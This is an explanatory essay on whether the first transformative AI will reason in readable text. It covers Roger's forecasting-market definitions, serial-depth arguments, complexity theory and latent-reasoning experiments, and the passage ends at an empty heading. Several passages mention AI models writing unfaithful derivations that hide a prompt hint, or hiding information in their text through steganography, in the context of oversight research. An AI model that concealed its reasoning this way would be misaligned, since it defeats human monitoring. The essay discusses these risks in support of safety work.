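# Will transformative AI be built mainly on text? The evidence for a forecast to 2100

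## What the question asks and how "text-based" is defined

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are very large by some stated measure, usually a comparison with the industrial revolution. The strongest AI systems of the 2020s grew out of language models, which learn from written text and produce text one piece at a time. Most of these systems also work through hard problems in writing before they answer, and they keep written notes during long tasks. It is unclear whether the first transformative system will still reason in writing, because by then AI might think in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read.

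Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, defined the question in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, a prediction market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The market runs to 2100 and stood at 47% in December 2025, on very little trading. Roger's definitions of "transformative" and "using text" are more useful than that figure, because people who agree about where AI is heading can still give different forecasts if they read those terms differently.

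### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of them; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 50,000. The model turns each token of the input into a vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, each layer has an attention block, which adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each vector separately.

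A forward pass is one run through the whole stack. At the end, the network assigns each token on its list a probability of coming next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over huge amounts of text and have it predict each next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the layers compute, so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable. The network learns grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument because these improve its predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward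 whatever scored well. Pretraining pushes the model to use words as people do, but reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards any words that lead to a right answer, even if a person would not choose them.

A model asked for 47 × 86 can try to produce the answer at once, or it can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. The written steps are called a chain of thought. They help because each later forward pass can use the text produced by earlier ones, so the model can build on partial results instead of working everything out in one pass. Models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, similarly write summaries of their earlier work, files of notes, and messages to other agents.

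### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over 50% of world wages. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

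Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers tend to imagine too small a change when they hear "industrial revolution". People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a much milder change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

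Economists prefer to define transformative AI by growth or automation. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). A higher threshold is "explosive growth", which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Karnofsky himself focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is stricter still, requiring unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

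Roger's measure is narrower than any of these and concerns the speed of AI progress itself. It looks for the first publicly announced system that can speed up progress in AI capabilities by a factor of 30. A system reaches this threshold if it lets the major labs, including the makers of their hardware, advance AI as far in 10 days as they would in 300 days if humans did all the mental work with no help beyond 2020-level AI. In the slower case, the labs may rearrange their resources and hire new people within the same budget.

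The threshold is lower than it sounds because every gain from AI tools since 2020 counts toward the required factor of 30. If such tools had already tripled the pace of research by some date, a further tenfold increase would be enough. The system must also be "publicly announced", so one that a lab uses in secret does not settle the question until the lab says it exists.

The choice of measure affects which system has to be text-based. AI research consists largely of code, papers, logs and chip designs, nearly all of which are text or close to it, so a system that has never processed a video might do it well. Such a system is less likely to be able to take over half of the world's paid work, since much of that work happens on farms, on building sites and in kitchens. Cameras and motors are therefore more likely to be needed under Karnofsky's wage test and the every-task definition than under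 Roger's measure.

They probably also point to a later date. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by the economist Ben Jones on how physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation, even with unlimited machine intelligence. A 30-fold speed-up inside AI labs could therefore come years before it shows up in growth statistics, and AI designs could change in between.

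Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid AI progress, with a "turbocharged economy", in which growth across many sectors comes first and runaway AI research later. On the silent path, AI would reach Roger's threshold at nearly the same time as it became transformative in any other sense. On the economic path, a system, perhaps of a different design, could meet a growth measure before any system met Roger's threshold. Unless another measure is named, "transformative AI" below means AI that meets Roger's threshold.

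### Four senses of "text-based"

"Text-based" can refer to any of four properties of an AI system. The system may have learned mostly from text. It may be a language model, which is a network whose training began with predicting the next token. It may reason in text, so that the steps between question and answer are readable words. Or it may use readable words for its memories and its messages to other AI systems. Current chatbots mostly have all four properties, so the four are easy to confuse.

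Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, is text-based in its training and construction but not in its reasoning. It starts with an ordinary language model pretrained on text in the ordinary way. When the model reasons, it feeds the last layer's output vector straight back into the first layer as the next input, instead of drawing a token at the end of each forward pass. This is latent reasoning, popularly called "neuralese".

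LLaDA, a text diffusion model, learned from text but is not built as a next-token predictor. It produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over repeated steps, rather than writing from left to right. Its intermediate states are still text, because each step takes in tokens (some of them masked) and outputs tokens, and nothing else passes between steps (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*).

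Sheffield and colleagues describe a possible memory design in which a model saves some of its internal vectors and reads them back in later sessions. Such a model could write out all its reasoning in plain English and still have a memory that no person can read.

A system's reasoning can also be text-based when its training is not. For example, a household robot might learn mainly from video but write a plan in words before it moves.

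Roger's definition covers reasoning, and memory insofar as it is used in reasoning, but sets no condition on training data. A scaled-up Coconut that had only ever processed text could therefore fail to meet the definition, while the imagined robot could meet it. Evidence about what AI will learn from is still indirectly relevant to the forecast, because a model that learned from human text already has a language to reason in. This is one of Roger's arguments for expecting text.

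### Roger's two conditions

For a system to count as "primarily using text", two conditions must both hold.

The text bottleneck is the more complicated of the two. While the system generates an answer, information must not pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without going through a "categorical format". A categorical format is a choice from a finite list, as opposed to a vector, whose entries can take any value. Most of the categories must correspond to words or pieces of words, in a way that makes sense to at least some human speakers when they read it. The format can carry a few bits beyond the words if they would fit in a color-coding scheme that people can understand. On a literal reading, a model whose list contained more codes for pieces of images than for words would fail.

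Serial operations are steps that must run one after another. Only heavy ones count, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions. Roger counts two in a standard attention block and two in a standard MLP block, or four per layer.

The other condition, "long thoughts", is that the system generates its answer using at least 1 million serial operations. This excludes systems that answer more or less by reflex, whatever medium they use. If a human neuron takes a millisecond to process its input and fire, as Roger supposes, a human brain would need about 17 minutes to perform a million serial operations.

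GPT-3 has 96 layers with four operations each, so it performs 384 operations per token, which Roger rounds to 400. Writing 1,000 tokens takes about 384,000 operations, too few for long thoughts. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 3.8 million, which is enough. The model reaches the threshold of one million operations at a little over 2,600 tokens, a few pages of prose. The longest stretch without words stays at 384 operations however much the model writes, because each forward pass ends in a token.

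### Why attention to earlier tokens does not lengthen the path

That last claim may look wrong because of attention. A model at its thousandth token draws on vectors from all 999 earlier positions, not only on the words there, so it might seem that computation that isn't expressed in words could build up from one position to the next.

It cannot, because of the order in which the layers work. When the vector at position 1,000 enters layer 10, the attention block there can draw on every earlier position, but only on the vectors those positions had when they entered layer 10, which are the output of layer 9. Those vectors depend in turn on the output of layer 8 at the same or earlier positions, and so on down. A chain of influence traced backwards therefore drops one layer at each step, whichever position it jumps to, and after at most 96 steps it reaches the bottom of the stack, where there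 are only tokens.

Anything a model computes in its top layers at position 999 can therefore reach the bottom layers at position 1,000 only through the token it wrote. Software normally stores the earlier vectors to avoid recomputing them, but this doesn't change the limit, because a vector stored at layer 10 is available only to layer 10 at later positions.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument precise. It represents the computation as a grid, with layers running upward and tokens running to the right. In a transformer, paths that don't pass through words can go up, or up and to the right, but never down. In a recurrent network, an older design that passes a running state from each token to the next, steps to the right also add length, so the longest path grows with the number of layers plus the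 number of tokens. In Coconut-style latent reasoning, paths can also return from the top layer to the bottom, so the length becomes roughly the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps.

The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, also calculate figures for real models. They use a much smaller unit than Roger, a simple operation on one or two numbers, and count how many must run one after another when as many as possible run in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the longest wordless path is at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T) operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length, the total is 11,662. The length of the text therefore accounts for only about 3% of the total, and only because adding up more numbers takes a slightly deeper tree of additions. Roger's coarser count doesn't include this effect.

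The result depends on the layers running in order. Sheffield and colleagues point to an exception, a proposed design that runs the same layers several times per token and shares stored vectors between rounds. In that design, the wordless path grows with every token.

### Cases near the line

Roger's example of a model that fails the definition is an image diffusion model with 100 layers that runs for 1,000 steps. Such a model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Each step passes a grid of numbers to the next, with no words involved, so the 1,000 steps form a single path of 100,000 layers. One heavy operation per layer would exactly reach Roger's limit, and two would exceed it. A transformer layer has four, which brings the total to 400,000. The table compares this case with several others.

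| Case | Serial operations in all | Longest stretch without words | Text bottleneck | Long thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writing 100 tokens | 38,400 | 384 | yes | no |
| GPT-3 writing 1,000 tokens | 384,000 | 384 | yes | no |
| GPT-3 writing 10,000 tokens | 3,840,000 | 384 | yes | yes |
| A GPT-3-sized network taking 3,000 latent steps in a row | 1,152,000 | 1,152,000 | no | yes |
| A 100-layer image diffusion model, 1,000 steps, four operations per layer | 400,000 | 400,000 | no | no |

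Roger uses GPT-3 writing 100 tokens as an example of a system with text bottlenecks. The example is slightly odd, because the model's 38,400 operations would be under the limit even if it wrote nothing readable.

The limit is generous. A network of GPT-3's depth could take 260 latent steps in a row, about 99,800 operations, and still pass, as long as only words carried over from each such stretch to the next. Outsiders suspect that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running some layers more than once per token. A model that does this would have to repeat a stack like GPT-3's 261 times to break the rule. Because each stretch can contain up to 100,000 operations, a system could perform a million operations, switch to words only nine times, and still count as primarily using text, even though it did nearly all of its thinking in vectors. Roger probably did not have such a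 system in mind.

The wording excludes an unbroken non-text channel that runs alongside the text. If a model writes tokens but also passes a vector from each forward pass to the next, the path through the vectors keeps getting longer, however much readable text the model also writes.

A model can also pass the test without being honest. Its text has to make sense to a reader, but Roger states that it does not have to be faithful. A model might pick up the answer from a hint in the prompt, write out a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint, and still meet the condition. In a companion essay from 2023, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger also allows that further training could lead a model to pack its English with hidden information that humans cannot read, a practice called steganography. The essay excludes scratchpads that are mostly opaque, though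 Roger acknowledges that this boundary is fuzzy.

More recent definitions place the boundary elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues coined "opaque serial depth" for the length of the longest computation without interpretable intermediate steps, but largely left users of the measure to decide which steps are interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety organization Redwood Research, supply a rule for deciding. An output counts as an interpretable step, or "bottleneck," if pretraining on human-understandable material gave it its initial meaning and developers have not since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. The rule depends only on design and training method, so a company can apply it before training anything.

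The two tests agree on most cases but differ on a few. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model fails Roger's test because no human speaker can make sense of the text, but its depth by the Redwood rule stays low. Many image diffusion models also have a low depth by the Redwood rule, because Sheffield and colleagues accept pictures as human-understandable, but Roger's image diffusion example fails Roger's test because it has no words.

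A model's classification can depend heavily on the rule used, as DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, shows. It refines a stretch of tokens over as many as 48 steps and passes vectors between steps along with the tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an opaque depth of 23,571 if the intermediate states count as readable, against 21,235 for a comparable ordinary Gemma model. If they do not, the depth is up to about 48 times that of a single step, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. DiffusionGemma has a high depth by the Redwood rule. By Roger's rule, it probably counts as text-based even if the intermediate states are unreadable, because 48 steps reach 100,000 operations only if each one contains more than 2,000, which would take over 500 layers.

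Sheffield and colleagues measure depth in much smaller units than Roger does. Their approximate formula gives a model of GPT-3's dimensions a depth of about 8,000, while Roger counts 384. At that ratio, Roger's limit is about 2 million of their units. They report that no open-source model that reasons in written words exceeds 17,000. Ordinary transformers are far below the limit, and bigger ones will not reach it soon. If the first transformative AI fails the test, the reason will almost certainly be a change in design.

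### Who decides, and why Roger asked

Roger personally resolves the market, judging both whether a system has sped up AI progress 30-fold and how that system computes. Since companies often keep their designs secret, Roger says speculation about architectures will have to serve as evidence. Bettors are therefore forecasting Roger's informed guess as well as the facts.

The market resolves on the first system to cross the threshold, and nothing built afterwards can change the answer. If that happens in 2029, the answer will depend on the designs of 2029. The 2100 date only allows for the first system to arrive much later, possibly after decades of changes nobody can now foresee.

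The market's text also contains no rule for the case in which no such AI has appeared by 2100. If that case resolved as "no", someone who thinks text has a 60% chance given that transformative AI arrives, and who gives its arrival by 2100 a two-thirds chance, as Karnofsky once did, would have to multiply the two and answer 40%. The chance that transformative AI will be text-based if it arrives, 60% in this example, is more useful.

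Roger asked the question because safety researchers have to choose what to work on before they know what the dangerous systems will look like, and some of their work is useful only if those systems reason in words. For example, methods for detecting or preventing steganography, the hiding of messages in a model's writing, are of little use if the model does not reason in writing. The companion essay also calls for oversight tools that could summarize the exchanges among thousands of model instances, pull out the crucial passages for people to inspect, and almost never miss one. Such plans are much more realistic if the models reason in text that people can read. Similarly, the results of research on the inner workings of today's language models might not apply to systems of another design.

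Roger argues that the most likely alternative to text-based AI is a black-box system trained end to end with reinforcement learning, which would be much harder to supervise. Roger does not claim that text guarantees safety.

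## Theoretical arguments about reasoning through words

Roger argues in a 2023 essay on "translucent thoughts" that the first AI able to automate all cognitive work could well be a language model that reasons in English. In Roger's view, pretraining on text is the most efficient way to get a system that can plan, but one forward pass is too short for a complicated plan. Writing lets the model think for much longer and requires almost no extra training, because the model has already learned to write in pretraining. If this is right, a system that thinks in vectors would need more extra training to think for that long.

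### Roger's premises and their weak points

The main argument for text pretraining is that it gives the model a lot of information. Human writing is dense with knowledge, and next-token prediction corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it one score for a whole attempt. Roger also thought the alternatives of the time could not plan, because vision models were bad at forming and judging plans, and explicit search, as in the Go program AlphaGo, did not carry over to the real world. Roger expected systems trained on many kinds of data, such as DeepMind's Gato, to do their hardest planning in language or lose to systems that did. Roger admitted that language models had not looked promising five years earlier, so something else could overtake them just as fast. With enough compute, agents trained by reinforcement learning might plan without producing any text.

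The premise about the forward pass concerns one particular plan, to defeat humanity, which Roger thinks needs more than 2,000 serial steps. (The essay counts one step per layer, while the market counts four.) Roger got this figure by extrapolating from published models, in which the number of layers grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.3. Starting from Chinchilla, an 80-layer DeepMind model, that gives about 2,000 layers for a model with 3,000 trillion parameters, which would need about a billion times Chinchilla's training compute. Roger calls the estimate highly speculative. Designers might also find ways to add thousands of layers or run more serial steps inside each pass. A trained network might use its steps better than a brain does and fit an advanced plan into a few thousand steps. An AI that was extraordinarily good at hacking might not need a plan at all, but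 that matters less for a forecast about AI research, where it is hard to see how acting without a plan could replace weeks of experiments and debugging.

Each token a model writes adds another forward pass. Most tokens contribute nothing to the reasoning, but if one in ten does, a model that writes 4,000 tokens gets 400 times as many useful serial steps as it would from a single pass. A model that reasoned in vectors instead would need new circuits to write and read them, and training could build those circuits only from occasional successes at the end of a long chain of reasoning. Roger thinks the same obstacle keeps models reasoning in English, since a model that turned its 50,000-token vocabulary into an efficient private code would have to relearn how to read, write and reason.

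Roger concedes that reinforcement learning might be much more powerful than this assumes once developers put enough compute into it, and they have moved in that direction. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, labs used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into later training. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply about equal amounts for the two.

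### What one forward pass cannot compute

Complexity theory defines a "too shallow" network exactly by modeling computation as a circuit of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where MAJORITY outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1.

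A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. Under standard conjectures, this means it cannot simulate every finite-state machine, decide whether a directed graph has a path between two points, or solve systems of linear equations (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*). A later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them in TC⁰.

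In a shuffling game, for example, five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE. "Move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD, and "Swap the third and fifth" gives EBDCA. The model must state the final order after a long list of instructions. If it writes down the current order after each instruction, it only has to do one easy step at a time, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that a transformer with one or two layers is enough. Without writing, the model has to combine the whole list inside its layers. No fixed number of layers can do that for lists of every length, unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals NC¹, which contains it. Few theorists expect the two to be equal.

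Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Networks that wrote out intermediate steps solved it, while accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing a number from one to five would give. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks that received the partial results as extra labels but could not write them out. These networks did not solve the task.

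Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. Each step computes one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the earlier text, the MLP block applies the gate, and the model writes the output as a token. That token then enters at the first layer, so all the layers are available again for the next gate.

How much reasoning through words helps a transformer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only as the logarithm of that length, the steps add essentially nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if it grows as a power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, though running a large model that many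 times is probably impractical.

### What looped layers gain instead

The cups example also shows why these theorems support Roger's argument less than they seem to. A network can merge the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and then keep merging the results in pairs, rather than process the instructions one at a time. Merging 1,024 instructions this way takes ten rounds.

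Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this into a transformer with 4 × log₂(n) + 5 layers for a list of n items. They calculate that 32 layers can handle up to 107 items and 80 layers about 440,000, though their construction rounds the logarithm up, which lowers the limits to 64 and about 262,000. Networks they trained on a similar task behaved much as predicted. Doubling the length of the list took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the network's width added only about seven items. So a deep model of ordinary design could in principle track shuffled cups through a very long list without writing anything.

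Looping removes the limit on length, because the model can repeat a block of layers more often when the input is longer. For a million instructions, Merrill and Sabharwal's looped design runs an eight-layer block 20 times and adds nine final layers, for a total of 169 layers. That is 676 of Roger's serial operations, compared with 384 in one pass of GPT-3. A model can therefore gain the full proven advantage of looping over written steps with far fewer than the 100,000 operations that Roger allows between words, so a lab could build such a model and still be building text-based AI.

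Looped networks can also finish in fewer rounds than networks that write out their steps. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that looped transformers and Coconut-style models need about as many iterations as a problem's circuit has levels, while the number of written steps grows with the total number of gates. In their tests on lists of 64 permutations, a looped network scored 0.8% with four loops, about the rate of random guessing among 120 arrangements, and 100% with six. A network that wrote its steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. At finding paths in graphs and comparing strings, however, networks that wrote 64 steps did slightly better than networks with eight loops. The proof also assumes a network large enough to hold every result on a level at once, so finishing in fewer rounds requires a larger network.

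Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably have no such shortcut. If the usual conjectures hold, even a loop count that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length is too small for these problems, and a model needs a long chain of steps, in words or in vectors. Nobody has shown whether planning a research program is more like working out a circuit's output or more like the cups problem.

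### How much a token can carry

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one 16-bit number. The vector the model computes just before choosing contains thousands of such numbers. With 10,000 of them, it could hold 160,000 bits, as much as about 9,600 tokens. The scenario *AI 2027* makes a similar calculation, quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, and concludes that writing is "hugely limiting".

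The comparison exaggerates the loss, because later positions can still read the earlier vectors through attention. The model loses only the route from upper layers back to lower ones, and it can often recompute what it needs from the text.

Many serial problems also need little memory. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the current order takes seven bits to record and fits into one token. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to machine vision, concludes that such problems are limited by the number of rounds, not by how much information each round can pass on. Keeping track of a large program or a half-finished proof takes far more memory, so a wider channel might help more with those tasks.

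A vector's capacity is useful only if the network can write information into it and read it back. Llama 3.1 8B can reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens from one input vector, about 40% of the number that the vector's 65,536 bits would allow at the full 17 bits per token. But finding such a vector takes a separate search for each text, whereas a model that reasons in vectors would have to produce a useful one in every forward pass. The final layer's output, the most obvious vector to send, may also be a poor choice. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed vectors from different layers into the next token's input and got better predictions from a layer somewhat below the top. They suspect that the final layer is too specialized in choosing the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway.

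### Why vectors make training slower

During pretraining, the whole text already exists, so the network can process all positions together, one layer at a time. It can start on position 1,000 without its own output from position 999, because the text already supplies the token at position 1,000. For a document of 10,000 tokens, a 96-layer network goes through 96 layers in sequence.

If each token also receives a vector from the top layer of the previous token, the first layer at position 1,000 can't run until the last layer at position 999 has finished. The same document then requires running 960,000 layers in sequence. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but chips built to do thousands of multiplications at once would be mostly idle.

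Some recurrent designs avoid this. According to *PRISM* (2026), a computer can merge the updates in pairs, like the cup instructions, if each new state is the old state multiplied by one matrix, plus a second matrix (S<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t−1</sub>A<sub>t</sub> + B<sub>t</sub>), and neither matrix depends on the old state. A vector that goes through a full stack of nonlinear layers at every token does not meet this condition.

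The trainer can also use an approximate method, which runs all positions in parallel with no carried vectors, shifts the resulting vectors one position to the right, and runs everything again with those as input. Each extra pass carries information one token farther. An exact result for 10,000 tokens could need 10,000 passes, but a handful can be enough if distant vectors matter little. Xiong and colleagues use two passes, and only in the last quarter of pretraining. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) added a carried vector to an existing model of 4.2 billion parameters and trained it with six passes. Because they computed gradients only for the last two, each token took about 2.9 times as much compute as in ordinary training.

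A factor of three is a much smaller obstacle than the one Roger envisaged in 2023. But the shortcut is weakest on long chains of exact steps, where vectors were supposed to help. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) tested several such methods on the permutation problem. Repeated passes of this kind took nearly as many rounds as the list had items. Newton's method, which also uses the slope of each update, needed only one round because the updates in that problem are linear. But it uses a lot of memory, and in another test the chip ran out.

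Reinforcement learning changes the comparison, because a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time whether or not it carries vectors. *13 Arguments* therefore expects recurrent designs to become more attractive as labs move compute into reinforcement learning. But training recurrent designs this way still takes extra care. When Cai and colleagues scored a model's attempts with three parallel passes instead of the exact vectors it had used, accuracy rose for 100 training steps and then fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Storing the original vectors and replaying them prevented the collapse. Replay is exact only if the attempts come from the current version of the model, which rules out setups that learn from the attempts of slightly older versions.

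### Does choosing a word help or hurt?

Roger's essay calls sampling "a feature, not a bug" because it selects the crucial information, removes noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the point about noise by comparing tokens to relays in a digital telephone network. Each relay identifies the signal it received and sends out a clean copy, so small distortions never add up. Vectors are more like an analog line, where every stretch adds some noise that can't be separated from the message later. A wrong token does more damage than a slightly wrong vector, but the model can find it later, go back and try another.

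Small differences in reliability matter a lot over long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

A commenter on the post asked why errors should build up across forward passes when they do not ruin one long pass, which is continuous from bottom to top. The reply was that errors do much more damage over hundreds of passes than over one. That seems right but incomplete, because a network could also learn to pull its vectors back toward a fixed set of values and so do its own rounding. *13 Arguments* points out that if recurrent networks had to learn such bottlenecks to work well, they would gain less by giving up tokens.

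A more serious problem for Roger's conclusion is that the noise argument favors discrete symbols of any kind. The LessWrong post suggests cutting the vocabulary to 1,000 or even 500 tokens and forcing the model to invent a compact language. Sheffield and colleagues mention an existing method, "abstract" chain of thought, whose tokens do not correspond to natural language. Such a system would keep the benefit of rounding but would not meet Roger's definition, because no human could read it. Only the difficulty of leaving a language the model already knows favors English specifically.

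The opposing argument is that choosing a word discards alternatives. A model that searches for a route through a maze in writing has to name one corridor and may have to come back later. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs a transformer whose vector holds many partial routes at once and extends all of them at each step. Trained networks developed something similar, even though their training had shown them only the best route. A model can also write down a list of candidates, but each one takes more tokens.

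Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, prove a result that partly supports both sides. A state that commits firmly to one option helps with exact calculation but hinders exploration, and an uncommitted state does the reverse. They cite scores for latent reasoning of 97.0% on ProsQA, a test that rewards exploration, and 34.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The natural design would therefore explore in vectors for a while and then commit in words, which Roger's definition permits as long as the stretches without words stay under the limit.

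Sampling also provides randomness. Some quantities, such as the number of solutions to certain logic formulas, are easy to estimate by random trials, and no efficient method without randomness is known. Xu and Sato prove that models that sample their reasoning steps can make such estimates where latent reasoning cannot, assuming that randomness is necessary. But their latent models are deterministic by definition, and an engineer could add random numbers to one.

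### Possibility and cost

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also count steps rather than financial cost. In Xu and Sato's permutation test, looping six times over 64 items means processing 384 positions, while reading the items once and writing 32 steps means processing 96. If the two networks are the same size, looping needs about a fifth as many sequential rounds but four times as much arithmetic. Xu and Sato argue that the two can take similar time on modern chips, because writing leaves much of a chip's computing power unused. A lab with plenty of chips and users who want fast answers might prefer looping, while a lab short of chips might prefer writing.

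Roger's argument is also mostly about cost. It depends on reinforcement learning being too weak, at prices labs will pay, to teach a model a better medium for reasoning than the one it learned in pretraining. No theorem addresses this, and the only way to find out is to train models to reason in other media and compare them with ordinary ones.

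## Experiments on reasoning in vectors instead of words

Since 2024, research groups have trained many small language models to do part of their reasoning in vectors. Most of these models use one of two mechanisms, which differ in where a vector goes after the model computes it.

Recurrent depth repeats some of a model's layers within a single forward pass. A token's vector goes through a few opening layers and then a middle block, whose output returns to the start of the same block for another round. After some number of rounds, the closing layers compute the next-token probabilities and the software draws a word. In the standard design, the loop's results can reach the first layer at the next token only through that word.

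In continuous thought, the mechanism in Coconut, the final vector of one forward pass becomes the input of the next. A model might do this six or twenty times before it goes back to writing. Each thought takes up a place in the sequence, as a written token would, while looping adds nothing to the sequence. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists this difference as an advantage of loops.

Continuous thought is the only method in which the stretch of computation without words grows as the reasoning gets longer. A model using it can therefore exceed the limit of 100,000 serial operations, as Roger counts them, by reasoning for long enough. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with two opening layers, a middle block of four and two closing layers. With 32 rounds of the middle block, each token passes through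 132 layers, or 528 serial operations, however many words the model writes. The model would need 6,250 rounds per token to exceed the limit.

### Coconut and its puzzles

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) gradually taught GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to use Coconut. The model first learned from solutions with every step in words. The researchers then replaced the first step with one or two continuous thoughts, later the second step as well, and so on until no written reasoning was left. At each stage they scored the model only on the remaining words, so the vectors could hold anything that helped predict those words.

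The tests were school math problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. In ProsQA, the harder set, each puzzle is a list of statements linking made-up terms such as "yumpus" and "rempus". The model has to find a path from one term to another past many dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
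| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens in place of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's vectors without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by almost 20 points while using fewer than a third as many tokens. But a model trained through the same stages with meaningless blank tokens in place of the vectors did about as well, and so did one with neither. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from gradually removing the written steps during training, and the vectors added almost nothing. On GSM8k, Coconut scored ten points higher than the model with blank tokens, but written reasoning scored higher still, using 25 tokens per problem compared with about eight for Coconut.

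The last row matters most for Roger's argument. A model that learned continuous thoughts without starting from written steps did no better than a model that only gave answers. Hao and colleagues conclude that models still need guidance to learn latent reasoning, which in their experiment came from language.

They also report signs that Coconut's vectors represent several possible reasoning paths at once. When they made the model switch to words after one thought, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to the term "lempus". After a second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. This looks like search, but a later analysis of Coconut, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), cautions against treating such patterns as explanations. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, argues from causal evidence that the trained weights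 matter more than the vectors that supposedly serve as a scratchpad. The blank-token results suggest the same for puzzles.

### Longer problems

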